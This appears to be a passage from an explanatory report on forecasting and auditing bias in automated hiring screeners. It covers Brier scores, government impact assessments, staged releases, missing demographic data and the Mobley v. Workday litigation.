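A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten separate predictions at 80%, six or fewer will come true about 12% of the time. Six out of ten is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, while sixty out of a hundred would be strong evidence.

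The Brier score measures how far probabilities were from what happened. For each prediction, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and squares the result, then averages across predictions. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose the screener's developer made four predictions:

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
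|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's rate is between 46% and 51% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| More than 17 positions have an impact ratio below 0.8 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The screener marks down career gaps and employers reject those applicants without a second look | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| At least one member of group B receives a demeaning reason | 86% | Yes | 0.02 |

The average is 0.91 / 4 = 0.23, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Nearly all of it comes from the second prediction, where the developer was confident and wrong. If all four probabilities had been right, the expected score would have been 0.13, but an event with a 10% probability should still happen one time in ten, so the developer would need results from many systems to know whether this was bad luck. Adding more predictions about the same screener helps less, because one surprise, such as an unusual customer, can make several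 of them wrong at once.

The Brier score also does not measure how far an outcome falls outside the forecast range. Rates of 30% and 45% for group B would both count as outside the range, so the record should include the actual figures beside the score.

### What official assessments require people to predict

Some governments already require organisations to assess automated systems, and their requirements differ in how much prediction they involve.

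Canada's federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with mostly fixed answers, before they automate an administrative decision. Officials choose, for example, whether the effects on people's rights, health and economic interests are likely to be small, moderate, high or very high, and how easily someone could reverse them. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, with stricter duties at the higher ones. The score is a prediction of how much the decision matters to the people it affects. Two systems that make the same kind of decision could get the same score even if one had a gap of 2 points between groups and the other a gap of 10.

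Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they have to describe how long and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those groups, and what they will do if the harm occurs. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but Article 27 does not cover most private employers, so most of the invented screener's customers would not have to write an assessment.

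New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no passing mark and doesn't cover age or disability.

| Assessment | What someone has to predict | What someone has to measure |
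|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | How severe and how reversible the decision's effects will be | Bias in the data and model before launch, with no fixed measure |
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Which groups the system will affect, and the risks to them | Nothing |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Nothing | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race |

None of the three requires an expected gap, a range or a probability. An Article 27 assessment could state that a system may disadvantage applicants with foreign degrees, which would look equally correct whether the system later unfairly rejected ten of them or ten thousand. The New York audit produces numbers that could be used to test a forecast, but nobody has to make one.

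### Whether organisations comply

New York has the most evidence on compliance. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the researchers couldn't tell an employer that was breaking it from one that had concluded it was exempt.

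Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation. Mills also cites a state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

Europe has no comparable evidence because the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Papers that give August 2026 as the deadline are out of date.

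US federal policy has moved away from this kind of measurement. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, which covers practices that have unequal effects without intent to discriminate. Applicants can still sue under the statute. The EEOC supported one such lawsuit, against the software company Workday, by citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency later deleted that guidance. Some states have gone the other way. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

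### Releasing the screener in stages

A staged release lets the developer check the forecast while few people depend on the system. Amsterdam, for example, dropped its welfare model after a pilot. The first stage has to be large enough to distinguish a tolerable gap from an intolerable one. In the hypothetical screener example, the developer stops if the measured gap exceeds 4 points. The next table shows how often the developer would stop if the true gap were 2 points, as expected, and if it were 5.

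| Applications in the first stage | From group B | Chance of stopping if the true gap is 2 points | Chance of stopping if the true gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 13% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | under 0.1% | 96% |

With 5,000 applications, the developer would miss a 5-point gap more than a quarter of the time. A larger stage would detect the gap more reliably but expose more people to it. With a gap of that size, group B would lose 500 recommendations in a stage of 50,000 applications, compared with 10,000 in a full year.

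These figures assume that applications are independent. If the same people apply many times and the screener treats them the same way each time, the developer learns much less from 10,000 applications than it would if each came from a different person.

The first customers may also differ from later ones; for example, employers that volunteer for a trial might have unusually careful recruiters. A developer could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which positions at each employer get the screener first and comparing them with positions where recruiters still do the screening. The comparison would also give an up-to-date figure for the human baseline, since the one in the record dates from before launch.

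A first stage can't reveal harms that need time or near-universal use. Feedback from retraining takes at least a year to appear, and people are rarely rejected everywhere until nearly every employer uses the same system. The developer therefore has to keep measuring results by group and by position. But frequent checks produce false alarms. If the developer tests 200 positions at the usual 5% level every quarter, it should expect about ten apparent gaps each time even if the screener treats everyone alike. It could require a gap to appear in two successive quarters before acting, but it would then act three months later.

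EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but it won't prescribe a standard format. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that moved the deadlines, dropped the plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore choose their own measures, which may make their results hard to compare.

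### Missing information about group membership

Checking any of these forecasts requires knowing which applicants belong to group B. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and that much missing data can determine whether a forecast looks right.

Suppose members of group B submit 200,000 applications to the invented screener but state their group on only 40% of them. The screener recommends 48% of those 80,000, exactly as forecast. If it recommends 50% of the other 120,000, the group's true rate is 49.2%, which is inside the forecast range. If it recommends 44% of them, the true rate is 45.6%, which is outside the range. The developer would see the same 48% in both cases.

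Analysts can estimate race when people haven't stated it. In the US they often combine a person's surname with the make-up of the neighbourhood. Mistakes in these labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 70% of the people an estimate places in group B belong to it, along with 5% of the people it places elsewhere. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the screener's decisions, then

measured gap = true gap × (0.70 − 0.05)

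A true gap of 5 points would appear as 3.25 points, below the 4-point limit, so the release would continue when it should have stopped. The developer could correct for this by checking the estimates against a sample of people who have stated their group, although people who volunteer that information may not be typical.

Disability is harder to measure. A surname doesn't reveal it, many people prefer not to disclose it, and US law generally stops employers from asking about it before a job offer. The category also covers conditions that a screener might treat very differently, so a selection rate for all disabled applicants could hide severe harm to blind people who can't use the web form. The developer may learn more from paired audits of specific signs, such as a long medical absence, and from testing with disabled volunteers.

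European developers have also faced a legal obstacle, because data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health. Developers of high-risk systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias, and the Digital Omnibus extends this exception to the organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems and models. The exception applies only when using the data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Anyone relying on it must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which includes the feedback loops described earlier.

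The exception does not require the newly covered organisations to test for bias. It also does not fill gaps in the data where applicants gave no answers. Because it does not let other parties access the sensitive data, it is of little help to outside researchers who want to check a company's figures.

The pymetrics study shows what outside access can add. The company agreed to give Bommasani and colleagues data until the end of 2025. They had to keep proprietary details confidential, but the company could not edit, restrict or veto their research. In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The later study still found adverse impact at dozens of positions, which it could detect only because it had records from actual use. Both findings can be true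 because seven models are a small sample and real applicants may differ from the people in a company's tests.

Few companies volunteer this much information. Raman and colleagues argue that companies offering general-purpose models should at least disclose whom they supply, or enough information for outside researchers to study how development choices affect fairness. They concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability. But when thousands of firms build a model into their own products, researchers can't begin to collect outcomes without knowing which firms use it.

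### What the Workday lawsuit has revealed

A court can order companies to hand over records that they would not otherwise publish. *Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known test of whether a court will do this for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). He and three other plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

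In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily approved the age claim as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports her reasoning that statistics could prove the net effect of a common policy even if the effect varied between units. A pooled gap could therefore support the plaintiffs' case, but a small pooled gap could hide larger gaps at particular positions, as the pymetrics totals did.

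On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law because Workday allegedly ran its screening from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. This is the same mechanism as the career-gap harm on the invented screener's list. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that she struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff this way.

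The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law.

Outcome data is hard to get even in court. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to produce the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this didn't waive the privilege. She also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand that data from them. She did order Workday to produce official reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same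 tools to hire.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes of applicants. They cite testimony that more than 356 million applications went through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. That total includes applications that the AI features didn't assess, because each customer chooses whether to switch those features on. Multiplying the total by an estimated gap would overstate the harm, possibly by a lot.

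Workday replied on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings, which are also one side's arguments. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data contain no ages, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation.

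Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is a fair reminder that a rejection doesn't show that AI was responsible, but it is poor evidence that the features make no difference. People who join a lawsuit about being rejected have mostly been rejected, so their experiences would look similar at both sets of employers even if the features had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. A better test would compare selection rates by age at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on. That would require the employers' records and the applicants' ages, and so far the plaintiffs' expert has had no age data.

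A hearing on 9 March 2027 will consider whether the case can continue as a group action. If the employers' records reach the court, the case could produce the largest comparison yet between a vendor's assurances and its results. A settlement could keep the numbers private.

### Why nobody keeps score

No public record appears to compare past fairness forecasts with outcomes. The incident databases list harms without the predictions that preceded them, and New York's audits report ratios that nobody was required to predict. An outsider would usually have trouble compiling such a record, because the only available forecast would be a general promise of fairness and the outcome data would be confidential.

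The law can discourage companies from supplying forecasts or the outcome data needed to check them. A written forecast that a screener will give group B 4,000 fewer recommendations a year might help a plaintiff show that the developer knew about the harm. Maatman and colleagues, who work for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers so that it stays privileged. This is sensible advice for a client, but it keeps the public from seeing the tests that would show whether a company's forecasts were accurate. A regulator could address this by accepting sealed forecasts before launch, opening them after a year, and limiting their use in lawsuits, though that limit would take evidence away from people the system had harmed.

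A forecast can also lead the developer to prevent the harm it predicts. If the developer expects a 5-point gap, repairs the screener and then measures 2 points, the forecast was useful but looks wrong. To score it, the developer could keep running the unrepaired version on the same applications without showing anyone its recommendations. This would show the gap that version would have produced, but not how recruiters and applicants would have reacted to it.
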